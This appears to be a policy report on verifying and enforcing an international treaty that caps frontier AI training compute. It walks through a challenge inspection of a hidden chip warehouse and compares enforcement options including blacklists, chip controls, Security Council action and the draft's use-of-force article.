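Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s must be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. Sixteen H100s would need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so a developer could hardly use undeclared hardware to break the main limit unless somebody had hidden chips.

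### Seven days or one

Suppose Countries B and D have joined the treaty. An engineer from B tells D's embassy that 1,000 undeclared chips in a warehouse in B have been training a model for five days, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second. The site is too small for D to check reliably by satellite. If the engineer is right, the chips have already performed 4.3 × 10²³ operations and will pass the limit in six days and 14 hours.

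B would already be in breach, because it has not declared the chips and did not report the training run, which passed the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP within its first three hours. The inspectors would not have to reconstruct the run to establish a violation, since finding more than 16 such chips in an undeclared building would be enough.

D can begin by raising its concern with B, and must then inform the Director-General and the Council. B has 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to explain itself. The drafters halved the ten days allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention because digital technology moves quickly, and MIRI suggests that even five days may be too long. If the explanation does not satisfy D, it can ask the Council for a challenge inspection. B must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's approval.

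D could also skip the consultation and request an inspection immediately.

| Time | If D consults B first | If D requests an inspection at once | Operations performed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | D notifies B | The Council meets and approves the inspection | 4.3 × 10²³ |
| 24 hours | | B must admit inspectors | 5.2 × 10²³ |
| 36 hours | B must acknowledge the message | | 5.6 × 10²³ |
| Day 5 | B must explain; D requests an inspection | | 8.6 × 10²³ |
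| Day 6 | The Council approves the inspection | | 9.5 × 10²³ |
| Day 7 | B must admit inspectors | | 1.04 × 10²⁴ |

On the slower route, inspectors arrive about ten hours after the run has passed the limit. The table includes a day for the Council to seek consensus before it votes. The draft requires this for "matters of substance", but the clause appears among the rules for technical changes, so it may not apply to inspections. If B's five days began only when it acknowledged the message, the slower route would take eight and a half days.

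The process could take much longer than seven days, because the draft sets no deadline for the Council to meet, for the two sides to agree on inspectors, or for the Council to rule on what the inspectors find. The draft also does not clearly let anyone stop the suspected run in the meantime. The agency can pause runs it is monitoring, but it is not monitoring this one, and the Council can impose restrictions only after finding a violation.

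### Counting the votes

Ten of the Council's 15 members, or two thirds, must be present for a vote. Approving an inspection takes "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means eight members. But for technical changes the draft counts only members "present and voting". If the same method applied to inspections, six votes would be enough at a meeting of ten, and fewer if some members abstained. The drafters should specify which method applies, because B would challenge an inspection that only six states had approved.

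The five permanent members of the Security Council have seats but no veto. If all five walked out, the ten elected members would still make up a quorum, and eight of them could order an inspection in the United States or China. If one elected member joined the walkout, the Council could not vote, even if the other nine members all supported the inspection. A lower quorum for inspections, or a rule that counts absent members as abstaining, would prevent six members from blocking an inspection by staying away.

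The draft also lets B vote on its own inspection if it has a seat on the Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention, the draft's model for challenge inspections, excludes both the accuser and the accused from the vote in *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. Under the convention, an inspection also goes ahead by default unless three quarters of all Council members vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. In a council of 15, that would take 12 votes, so D would need only four members to refuse to block the inspection, compared with eight to actively support it under the ISIA draft.

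The convention's rule is better for AI, because many governments would rather abstain than openly accuse a powerful state. But no member has used it, so nobody knows how it would work in a bitter dispute. The rule would also make harassment easier. The ISIA draft limits this danger by allowing at most 20 challenge inspections a year in any one state, a number that a majority of the Council can change. Twenty is plenty for a country with three data centres but may be too few for one with hundreds.

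Two months after the book that accompanied the ISIA draft came out, MIRI published the successor agreement by Scher and colleagues. It keeps the deadlines but replaces the 15-seat Council with one that initially consists of the United States and China, which must agree on every inspection. An inspection in B could be approved faster because only two governments have to agree, but neither the United States nor China could be inspected against its will. Both would receive all the agency's information and keep checking on each other through their own intelligence services. The United States might therefore still learn of a violation in China after China had blocked an inspection, but it would have much less evidence to show anyone else.

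### Inspectors at the gate

Once the Council has approved the inspection, B has 24 hours to open the warehouse. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state longer, up to 36 hours after inspectors enter the country, just to bring them to the edge of the site. During the 24 hours, officials from the agency or a member state may watch the warehouse and search people and vehicles that leave it.

These searches would make it hard to remove the chips. A thousand of them fill 125 servers at eight per server, and someone would have to load those onto lorries. But B's staff could send the model's weights abroad over the internet and erase the training records before the inspectors arrived. The inspectors would then probably find the hardware and signs of heavy use, such as the electricity bills, but not the model. The agency could reduce this risk if it could order B to disconnect the site from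 the internet, though it would have trouble checking from outside whether B had done so.

B could cause more trouble by rejecting inspectors. Both B and D must approve the team, so the agency keeps lists of approved inspectors. If B could still reject names on the day, it could reject all of them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, states have 30 days from receiving the first list of proposed inspectors to accept or refuse them, long before any particular accusation. The Director-General then chooses the team. An AI treaty should copy this, and add that a state loses the right to refuse inspectors once it has refused too many.

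B could not leave the treaty before the inspection procedure ended. A member must give 12 months' notice, during which it must let the agency oversee the removal or disabling of its large chip clusters. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends only four months' notice, because the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long and members might need to respond to a rival outside the treaty. Even four months would be much longer than the inspection procedure.

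If the inspectors find the 1,000 chips, the Council can rule that B has violated the treaty, require closer monitoring, order B to give up the chips and call for sanctions. It can also recommend that members take "protective actions", which under Article XII include the use of force.

### The same warehouse in a non-member

If the warehouse is in Country A, which has not joined, most of the procedure fails.

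| Step | Member B | Non-member A |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the accusation | Must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain within five days | May ignore it |
| Admitting inspectors | Must do so within 24 hours of the Council's approval | Only if it agrees |
| Searching people and vehicles that leave the site | Treaty permits it | Only if A agrees |
| Protecting the engineer | Must prevent retaliation | No duty, but members must offer asylum |
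| Ruling on a violation | The Council may rule against B | A has made no promise to break |

The Council can still ask A for information, and D can still watch the site by satellite. The draft encourages other members to help with detection in non-member states but does not oblige them to. It requires access from "the nation in which the site is present", but despite the broad wording, this cannot bind A, because A has not accepted the treaty.

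A could agree to inspections without joining. The drafters hope that Taiwan, the home of TSMC, would do this. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it already admits IAEA inspectors under an agreement with the agency and the United States. This would work for a government that wanted to reassure others, but members would have to rely on outside pressure if a government had something to hide. The draft denies non-members access to large AI chip clusters and chip-making equipment, but that would not remove the 1,000 chips A already has in the warehouse.

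### Ordering, judging and punishing

The Executive Council orders the inspection, judges the result and calls for penalties. Combining these functions saves time, because a council that already knows the case can decide sooner than a court that has to start from the beginning. The drafters want rulings to come fast enough that frightened governments will wait for them before acting on their own. States are also more likely to apply sanctions if they took part in the finding behind them. Having fewer bodies handle the evidence limits how many people see the companies' secrets and the intelligence reports that members have shared.

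But the same eight governments could vote for the inspection, the finding and the penalty. After forcing a disputed inspection on B, they would be embarrassed to find nothing wrong, and some of them might gain from weakening a competitor. The draft does little to restrain them. It requires "credible information" for an inspection but sets no standard of proof for finding a violation. It also makes condemning a state easier than removing the Director-General, which takes a two-thirds majority.

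B would have no clear right of appeal either. The Conference considers compliance matters that the Council reports to it, but the draft does not explicitly let the Conference overturn a ruling. The inspectors report to the Council, which can recall their Director-General. The draft does not require the Council to show the inspectors' report to the other members.

The Council's defenders could reply that eight governments from different regions are harder to capture than a small panel of judges. That is a fair point about bribery but a weaker one about politics, because eight governments can share an interest in punishing B or in leaving a powerful ally alone.

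Who makes the finding may matter even more if members have few ways to enforce it. Finke assumes that members cannot shut down each other's AI infrastructure and expects great powers to comply mainly to protect their reputations. The finding would hurt B's reputation much less if B could plausibly blame it on its rivals.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also leaves the final judgment to its Council, but separates the functions a little more. The Director-General sends the inspectors' final report to every member. Both the accuser and the accused may take part in the Council's review. The Council also considers whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection and, if so, whether the accuser should pay some of the cost. An AI treaty could adopt these procedures without creating a new organ.

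### A version with separate organs

A fuller separation might work as follows:

1. A judge decides within 12 hours whether the information is credible enough for an inspection, and can order the suspected chips switched off in the meantime.
2. The Director-General picks inspectors from a list that members approved in advance. They report the facts to every member, along with B's reply.
3. A panel of other judges, advised by technical experts, rules within two weeks on whether B broke the treaty. B may appeal, but the chips stay off.
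4. The Council decides on penalties. It may decide to do nothing, but it cannot change the ruling.

The first step develops a suggestion by Scher, who lists search warrants approved by an international judge among the ways to verify research bans. He proposes appointing this judge with the host country's consent. B should have to give that consent when it joins the treaty, because otherwise it could block an inspection by rejecting every candidate.

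In the warehouse case, the judge would order the chips turned off after they had performed at most 4.8 × 10²³ operations, less than half the limit. Inspectors could enter by hour 36, half a day later than under the ISIA draft at its fastest but five and a half days earlier than if D consulted B first. If B ignored the order, the inspectors would still arrive before the run reached the limit.

A mistaken order would cost little at a site of this size. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so 1,000 would cost roughly $31 million. If the chips last four years, leaving them idle for a week wastes about $150,000 of their value, which the agency could repay. Switching off a data centre with a hundred thousand chips that runs services for hospitals and banks would be far more disruptive, so the judge might limit the order to large training jobs and let the existing services continue. Inspectors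 would then have to verify that the remaining work was harmless.

| | ISIA draft | US–China successor | Separate organs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves an inspection | A majority of the 15-seat Council | The United States and China together | A judge |
| Who decides whether there was a violation | The same Council | The United States and China together | A panel of other judges |
| Who decides on penalties | The same Council | The United States and China together | The Council |
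| How the accused could block the process | With allies, by voting against it or staying away | By veto, if it is one of the two | By disobeying, or by obstructing the appointment of judges |

Separation would give B a fairer hearing and make the finding more credible to states that distrust the Council. It would also let the panel record a violation even if the Council decided that punishing B was unwise. The disadvantages are extra staff, more people with access to secrets, and possible fights over appointments like those that disabled the WTO's Appellate Body. The Council might ignore rulings it had no part in making, and a series of unpunished violations could damage the treaty more than a few political compromises would.

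Governments may reject the experts' judgment too. Finke discusses a council of experts that would decide when AI was safe enough to relax the limits, and warns that states may weigh the dangers differently from the experts. The panel could avoid much of this disagreement by ruling on things that can be counted, such as whether B had more than 16 undeclared chips, and leaving the Council to judge how dangerous the model was.

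The fairer procedure is worth the extra hearings, provided the judge can stop the suspected run at the start. Otherwise, each hearing would give B more time to train. If the United States and China insisted on a veto over inspections, the judge could still review each request and publish the decision. Either country could then keep inspectors out, but it would have to do so openly, after an independent judge had found the evidence credible.

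## Enforcement against members, non-members and companies

Even if a regulator ruled within days that a data centre had broken the training limit, somebody would still have to switch off the machines. International bodies often have the authority to decide a case but no power to enforce the decision. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted illegally by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining Nicaragua's harbours, and that it owed compensation. The United States rejected the judgment, and when Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to call for compliance, it vetoed the resolution. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim.

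An AI regulator would depend in the same way on what governments, and companies obeying those governments' laws, were willing to do for it. Their options, in rising order of force, are:

| Means | Who acts | Against whom | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicity and suspension | The regulator and its members | Members | The treaty |
| Fines, closures and prosecutions | National authorities and courts | Companies and people within their reach | Members' own laws |
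| Blacklisting | The regulator publishes a list, and companies respond | Any state | Members' power over their own companies |
| Refusing entry | Port or market authorities | Ships or products from any state | Control of territory |
| Trade limits | Members | Non-members | The treaty and members' control of their borders |
| Chip and cloud restrictions | Exporting states and cloud companies | Any state or company that needs them | Export and licensing laws |
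| Security Council measures | UN members | Any state, unless a permanent member objects | Chapter VII of the UN Charter |
| Sabotage and military action | Individual states | Any state | Disputed |

### Publicity, suspension and national penalties

Publicity is easy to use, but its record is poor. The Paris Agreement on climate change relies heavily on it. According to Finke, new national climate plans were due in February 2025, and by September only 57 of the 194 parties had submitted one. If the prospect of embarrassment did not persuade most governments to submit a plan on time, it is unlikely to persuade a government to abandon a valuable AI model.

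Members can also suspend a violator's privileges. In April 2021 the members of the OPCW, the chemical weapons organisation, took away Syria's vote after investigators had blamed its air force for several attacks. The Syrian government still denied everything, and real cooperation began only after it fell in December 2024. Members of an AI treaty could withhold more than a vote, such as the right to buy advanced chips. But they should not expel a violator or suspend its duties, because inspectors would then lose access to its territory.

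National penalties are much stronger, at least against companies. A member can fine a developer, close its data centre or imprison its managers. But a government may shelter its own company. EU law partly addresses this problem by making the European Commission's fines enforceable in every member state, where national authorities may check only that the decision is authentic. If an AI treaty had a similar rule, other members could seize a company's assets in their territory to collect a fine for breaking the treaty, even if its home government refused to collect it.

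A state with an important market can also punish foreign companies for what they do elsewhere. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the United States almost $9 billion for handling payments that broke American sanctions on Sudan, Iran and Cuba. It paid because it could not do business without access to US dollars.

### Blacklists

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets standards against money laundering, publishes two lists of countries with weak controls. The grey list names countries that have promised to fix the weaknesses, and the black list names those with the most serious failings. FATF has no founding treaty and cannot fine anyone, but FATF (2025) asks governments to require extra checks on transactions involving blacklisted countries and, in the worst cases, to apply countermeasures.

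Grey-listing carries no formal restrictions, but it can still be costly. A bank's own regulator may punish it for handling dirty money, and checking every customer from a listed country is expensive, so some banks stop dealing with those customers.

Researchers disagree about how much grey-listing reduces capital inflows. Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 89 mostly emerging and developing economies and found an average fall of 7.6 per cent of GDP. They noted that some earlier studies had found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, put the fall at 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Their estimate is probably lower in part because they tried to exclude the effect of what banks had already done while the country was still under review. They also found that inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per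 cent of the loss after a country left the list.

Most listed countries reform. By October 2024, the FATF had publicly named 112 countries and territories, and 85 of them had made the required changes and left the process, according to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page by SAMIFIN, Madagascar's financial intelligence unit.

The black list has done much less to change the countries on it. In February 2021 it contained only Iran and North Korea, which had little foreign banking left to lose. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that both were still on the list in October 2026, together with Myanmar. Large economies present another difficulty. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not blacklisted it.

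An AI regulator could publish a list of states that failed to enforce the training limit. Members would then have to require their chip sellers, cloud companies and banks to check customers from those states. This would put pressure on a middle-sized country that hoped to attract foreign data centres, but very little on a government that had its own chips and money. The FATF's experience suggests that such a government might never appear on the list.

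### Ships in port and trade in CFCs

Port authorities can lawfully apply treaty standards to ships from countries that never joined the treaty. They inspect foreign ships that enter their ports and detain the dangerous ones until the owners repair them. A ship that repeatedly fails inspection can lose access to all the ports in the region. The main shipping conventions require members to give ships from non-member states "no more favourable treatment" than members' ships, so an owner gains no advantage in these ports by registering a ship in a non-member state.

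European countries and Canada coordinate their ship inspections through an agreement called the Paris MoU. In 2025 their inspectors carried out 16,474 inspections, detained ships 688 times and issued 19 bans, according to IIMS's *Rising detention rates and recurring areas of concern* (2026). Detention rates vary widely by country of registration. Paris MoU's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) shows that 44 of 138 inspections of ships registered in Cameroon led to detention between 2023 and 2025 (32 per cent), compared with about 4 per cent for all ships in 2025.

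It is harder to tell whether the system has made shipping safer. Bans fell from 32 in 2017 to 19 in 2025, but the detention rate rose from 3.15 per cent in 2018 to 4.18 per cent. Inspectors also concentrate on ships they consider risky, so these figures do not represent shipping as a whole. Owners can avoid the inspections by trading in other regions, though this is becoming harder. Authorities in Asia and the Pacific carried out a record 35,546 inspections in 2025, according to World Ports' *Record number of inspections carried out by Tokyo MOU in 2025*.

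The same principle would let AI treaty members keep unlicensed models off their markets. Unlike a detained ship, however, a model that one country blocks keeps running everywhere else.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer, went further and restricted trade with non-members themselves. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. A non-member was exempt if it showed that it met the treaty's standards.

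Every UN member had joined the Montreal Protocol by 2009. Its trade limits were part of the reason, because a country that stayed out could not sell CFCs to members and would have trouble buying them. Members also set up a fund in 1990 to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and China and India joined soon afterwards. An AI treaty would probably need a similar combination of pressure and help. It should also copy the protocol's exemption for non-members that follow its rules, which would let Taiwan keep trading in chips under inspection even if its disputed status prevented it from joining.

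### Chips and cloud access

Frontier AI depends on a few suppliers, so restricting chips could hurt a violator more than restricting most other goods would. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* (the ISIA draft) would deny non-members AI chips and require members to get the agency's permission before selling them any other chip made with 28-nanometre or newer technology. These include many chips for cars and household electronics, so the rule could damage a non-member's whole economy.

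Cutting off supplies can cripple a single company, but the government that imposes the ban may later lift it as part of a deal. In April 2018 the United States banned American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over illegal exports to Iran and North Korea. Within weeks ZTE stopped most of its operations. President Trump intervened after an appeal from China's president, and the United States lifted the ban in July in return for a $1 billion fine and changes to ZTE's management.

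Controls on a whole country are easier to evade. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $31,000 per chip, $160 million would buy about 5,000 H100s. Running at full speed, they could reach the ISIA draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than two and a half days. The US Justice Department announced in December 2025 that it had broken up the network. That month, Trump said Nvidia could sell some of the same chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

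Gomes also points to DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model that its developer claimed in January 2025 could rival leading American systems despite the controls. He argues that restrictions push users towards unsupervised suppliers unless they have a supervised alternative. The ISIA draft gives member states such an alternative by letting them keep using chips under inspection. It offers non-members much less in order to make them join, but this may instead encourage them to build their own chip industries.

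Cloud companies could act faster than customs officers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that cloud companies refuse large amounts of computing power to unlicensed developers and decline to run unlicensed models. A cloud company in a member state could therefore stop a training run by a customer from a non-member state without anyone having to enter that state. Heim and colleagues warn that customers would move to countries with weaker rules unless many governments took part. Some leading developers also own their data centres, so they would have to enforce the restrictions against themselves.

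A regulator might eventually be able to enforce a limit through the chips themselves, without the owner's cooperation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests revoking the licences that chips need to operate, or making chips deactivate themselves when they exceed a cap on computation. Either method could stop a data centre in a state that admitted no inspectors, but only if the chips already had reliable mechanisms for it built in.

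### The Security Council and the veto

The UN Security Council is the only body that could lawfully impose AI rules on a state that had rejected them. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it can decide that a situation threatens international peace, order sanctions and authorise military action. Its decisions bind all UN members. A decision needs votes from nine of the Council's 15 members, and any of the five permanent members can veto it.

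The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly enough that it could cover dangerous AI development. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. In 2004 Resolution 1540 required every state to pass laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists and other private groups. A similar resolution could require every state to license large training runs.

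After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes under inspection, and kept severe sanctions in place. The failure to find stockpiles after the 2003 invasion suggests that these measures had largely worked, though the sanctions caused great hardship among ordinary Iraqis. Sanctions have been less effective against North Korea. The Council imposed them after the country's first nuclear test in 2006, although North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty three years earlier. North Korea has since carried out five more nuclear tests. China and Russia vetoed further sanctions in May 2022, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed an extension of the mandate of the experts who monitored the existing sanctions.

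Permanent members can agree in advance not to let a veto block sanctions. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto could help restore the sanctions but not block them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China dispute that this was lawful, which weakens the sanctions in practice. An AI treaty could include a snapback too, but the permanent members would have to agree to it, and they are unlikely to accept one that applied to themselves.

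### Article XII and the right of self-defence

Article XII of the ISIA draft would let a member use force without waiting for the Security Council or for the agency's own Executive Council. The member needs "credible evidence" that someone is pursuing, or "imminently intends" to pursue, superintelligence in violation of the treaty. It may then sabotage the work with a cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. These "protective actions" may target members, non-members and states that have withdrawn.

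The article requires the action to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Outside emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council. The member must explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat is over, and it may not annex territory or try to change the government. The Executive Council reviews each action only after the member has taken it.

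The trigger is broad because the draft presumes that unauthorised training above its limits aims at superintelligence. According to Scher and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the draft's limit. If a state secretly trained a similar model, another state could claim that the article applied. An air strike in response should fail the proportionality test, but the attacking state would be the first to judge whether it did.

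The UN Charter forbids the use of force between states, except with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence. The draft relies on Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". States and lawyers disagree about how early that right begins.

- On the narrowest reading, the attack must already have begun.
- Many governments accept self-defence against an imminent attack. They often cite an 1837 incident in which British forces crossed the Niagara River and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. US Secretary of State Daniel Webster later wrote that such a raid required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".
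- The broadest reading lets a state act against a danger that is still developing. The United States argued in its 2002 security strategy that it could not wait until hostile states with weapons of mass destruction were about to attack. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general rejected this in 2004, and said that states should take such cases to the Security Council.

State practice gives the broad reading little support. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. In June 2025 the United States told the Council that its strikes on Iranian nuclear sites were collective self-defence, but many international lawyers disagreed. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 strikes as a precedent for Article XII, but the fact that a powerful state carried out such strikes does not show that the law permits them.

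Supporters of Article XII could argue that a threat should count as imminent when the last chance to prevent the harm arrives. If superintelligence would be uncontrollable as soon as it existed, that chance would come during training, perhaps months before anyone was harmed. The argument is reasonable if one accepts the premise, but nobody can say which training run would be the last safe one to interrupt, and governments that disagreed about the risk would disagree about whether they were under threat.

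Self-defence also requires an armed attack, and a company trying to build a useful product is not planning one. The danger is closer to an industrial accident. International law sometimes excuses drastic action against accidents on the grounds of "necessity". In 1967 Britain bombed the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker wrecked in international waters, to burn off its oil, and no state protested. But the crew had already abandoned the ship, and necessity cannot justify an attack on another country.

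Members also cannot change these rules by treaty. Under Article 103 of the Charter, a state's duties under the Charter prevail over its other agreements. A treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states may not contract out of it, such as the ban on aggression. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties does not allow states to save the rest of the treaty by removing the conflicting clause. A court would probably avoid this result by reading Article XII as permitting only lawful self-defence, but then the article would add nothing to the rights states already have.

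Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a treaty could leave the threat of force unstated, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to state it because they think deterrence is central to the treaty, and because a written article can include safeguards against abuse. These reasons are sensible, but military action has a mixed record even when it hits its target. The Stuxnet cyberattack, reportedly by the United States and Israel, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran later installed thousands more. The 2025 strikes badly damaged Iran's nuclear sites but left inspectors unable to account for its enriched uranium. A strike on a data centre could likewise destroy the chips but leave copies of the model elsewhere, in a country that no longer admitted inspectors.

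### Leaving the treaty

A state that expects punishment may leave the treaty. Arms control treaties usually allow a state to withdraw if it decides for itself that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its "supreme interests".

| Agreement | Notice required | Use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
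| Paris Agreement | 1 year | The United States left, rejoined and left again |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 12 months, or longer if the state is at war | None |
| ISIA draft | 12 months | Only proposed |
| Finke's AI agreement | 4 months | Only proposed |

North Korea suspended its 1993 withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before it was due to take effect. In January 2003 it claimed it had to wait only the one remaining day. Many governments still do not recognise the withdrawal, and the Security Council demanded in 2006 that North Korea reverse it, but neither brought the inspectors back. An AI treaty should at least require a state that suspends its withdrawal to start the notice period again.

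Finke notes that a notice period of four months would be fairly short, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. He would omit the right to leave if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of catching up. Under the Vienna Convention, a state generally cannot leave a treaty that has no exit clause unless the other parties agree or the parties originally intended to allow withdrawal. Finke would also limit the commitment by having the agreement end after five years unless the parties approved conditions for relaxing the limits or extended it by two years.

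The ISIA draft makes leaving much harder by requiring a departing state to give up its large chip clusters. This would stop a state from using its membership to build up chips and then leaving with them. But a government that had decided to race for superintelligence would be more likely to cheat while still a member, or to break the exit rules openly, than to hand over its chips. Harsh exit terms could also discourage states from joining.

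### When the violator is the United States or China

Most of these means are much weaker against the two leading AI powers. Either can veto Security Council measures, and both have nuclear weapons, so no sensible government would bomb their data centres. Blacklisting works best on countries that depend on foreign banks and investors. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies. Foreign banks could hardly stop dealing with the United States.

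Other governments could still act in their own markets against American and Chinese companies. The European Union, for example, can fine a developer or exclude its models, but the developer's government may retaliate. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business in September 2025, Trump threatened new tariffs.

Chip restrictions would be hard to organise against the United States. Gomes cites Epoch AI data showing that the country has about three quarters of the world's computing power in large AI clusters, and China about 15 per cent. Taiwan and the Netherlands could in theory refuse to supply American companies with new chips and chipmaking machines, but both rely on the United States for military protection. Restrictions on China have more effect, but China has retaliated with its own. In October 2025 it announced sweeping export controls on rare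 earths, which manufacturers need for electronics and weapons. Within weeks the United States suspended a new rule that would have extended its export restrictions to thousands of Chinese subsidiaries, and China suspended its new controls.

If either power broke the limit, the most credible penalty would be for the other to stop observing it too. That threat helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union in their arms treaties, and it can be carried out without a court or a vote. It works only if both governments prefer a mutual limit to a race, and if each can detect cheating before the other gains a decisive lead. If the threat failed to deter cheating, carrying it out would set off the race that the treaty was meant to prevent.

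Scher and colleagues describe alternatives that would not require resuming the AI race. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large chip clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could confiscate them. They could also require new chips to contain locks that stop them working without regular approval from several governments. Both countries would have to trust that neither a rival nor a hacker could use the switches to disable computers their economies depended on. The locks would not cover chips made before the agreement.

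## Political obstacles: what the major powers accept and refuse

Neither the United States nor China has agreed to let anyone else inspect its AI chips, let alone switch them off. The international AI bodies that existed in late 2026 could publish reports, hold meetings and help poorer countries use AI. Other governments called for stronger oversight that autumn, but a regulator without the two leading powers would miss most frontier training.

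### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025 through Resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members and assesses evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies, researchers and campaigners. The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 163 countries sent delegations.

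Neither body can enter a data centre or give anyone an order. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the panel's co-chairs even declined to recommend policies in its first report, because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence. This may protect the panel's credibility, but it leaves governments to decide how to respond to the findings.

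The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue so far has a mandate for only one more session, in New York in May 2027. Tony Oweke, who helped to create both bodies as an adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker that states can review them only in 2027 or 2028. The United States resisted even these modest arrangements. In February 2026 it was one of only two countries to vote against appointing the panel's members.

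### The Shanghai organisation

Twenty-nine states signed the treaty of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, lists 37 members after eight more states joined. They include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa, but not the United States or any European Union country.

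The agreement needs three ratifications to enter into force. China's legislature voted to ratify it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). China was the first state to ratify, and its foreign ministry now counts 38 founding members, according to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

According to Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, the agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. WAICO is supposed to match suppliers of AI with countries that need it, build up members' skills, and coordinate their rules and technical standards. A council of all the members decides by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting. Two thirds of the members must attend, so if only three states had ratified, two of them could make every decision.

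The voting rule leaves open whether a decision binds a member that voted against it. Magliveras thinks WAICO might adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. The speciality principle makes this doubtful, since a mandate to coordinate rules may not include the power to impose them. Magliveras describes the organisation's voting, finances and exit terms, but no inspections, penalties or procedure for disputes between members. A member that disliked a decision could leave on a year's notice. WAICO is therefore much weaker than the organisation of the same name that Völkerrechtsblog proposed, which would have monitored compliance.

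WAICO's funding could create conflicts of interest if its members later gave it stronger powers. With the council's approval, it can accept money from companies, presumably including developers whose models it might then have to judge.

### What governments asked for in 2026

The United States has rejected UN control of AI more plainly than any other major power. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science director, told the Security Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Trump repeated the point a year later when he attacked a "globalist scheme".

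The American government also avoids compulsion at home. A presidential order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release, but expressly rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tanner and colleagues. On 29 September Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms partly as "police yourselves". Reuters reported on 3 December that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, so the accord may produce some independent checking. But an international body that certified national licensing, as Trager and colleagues propose, would have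 no American licensing to certify.

Trump has been more willing to deal with China directly. Besides setting up the channel for AI incidents, the two governments discussed AI in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reports that no written statement released after the talks contained this promise.

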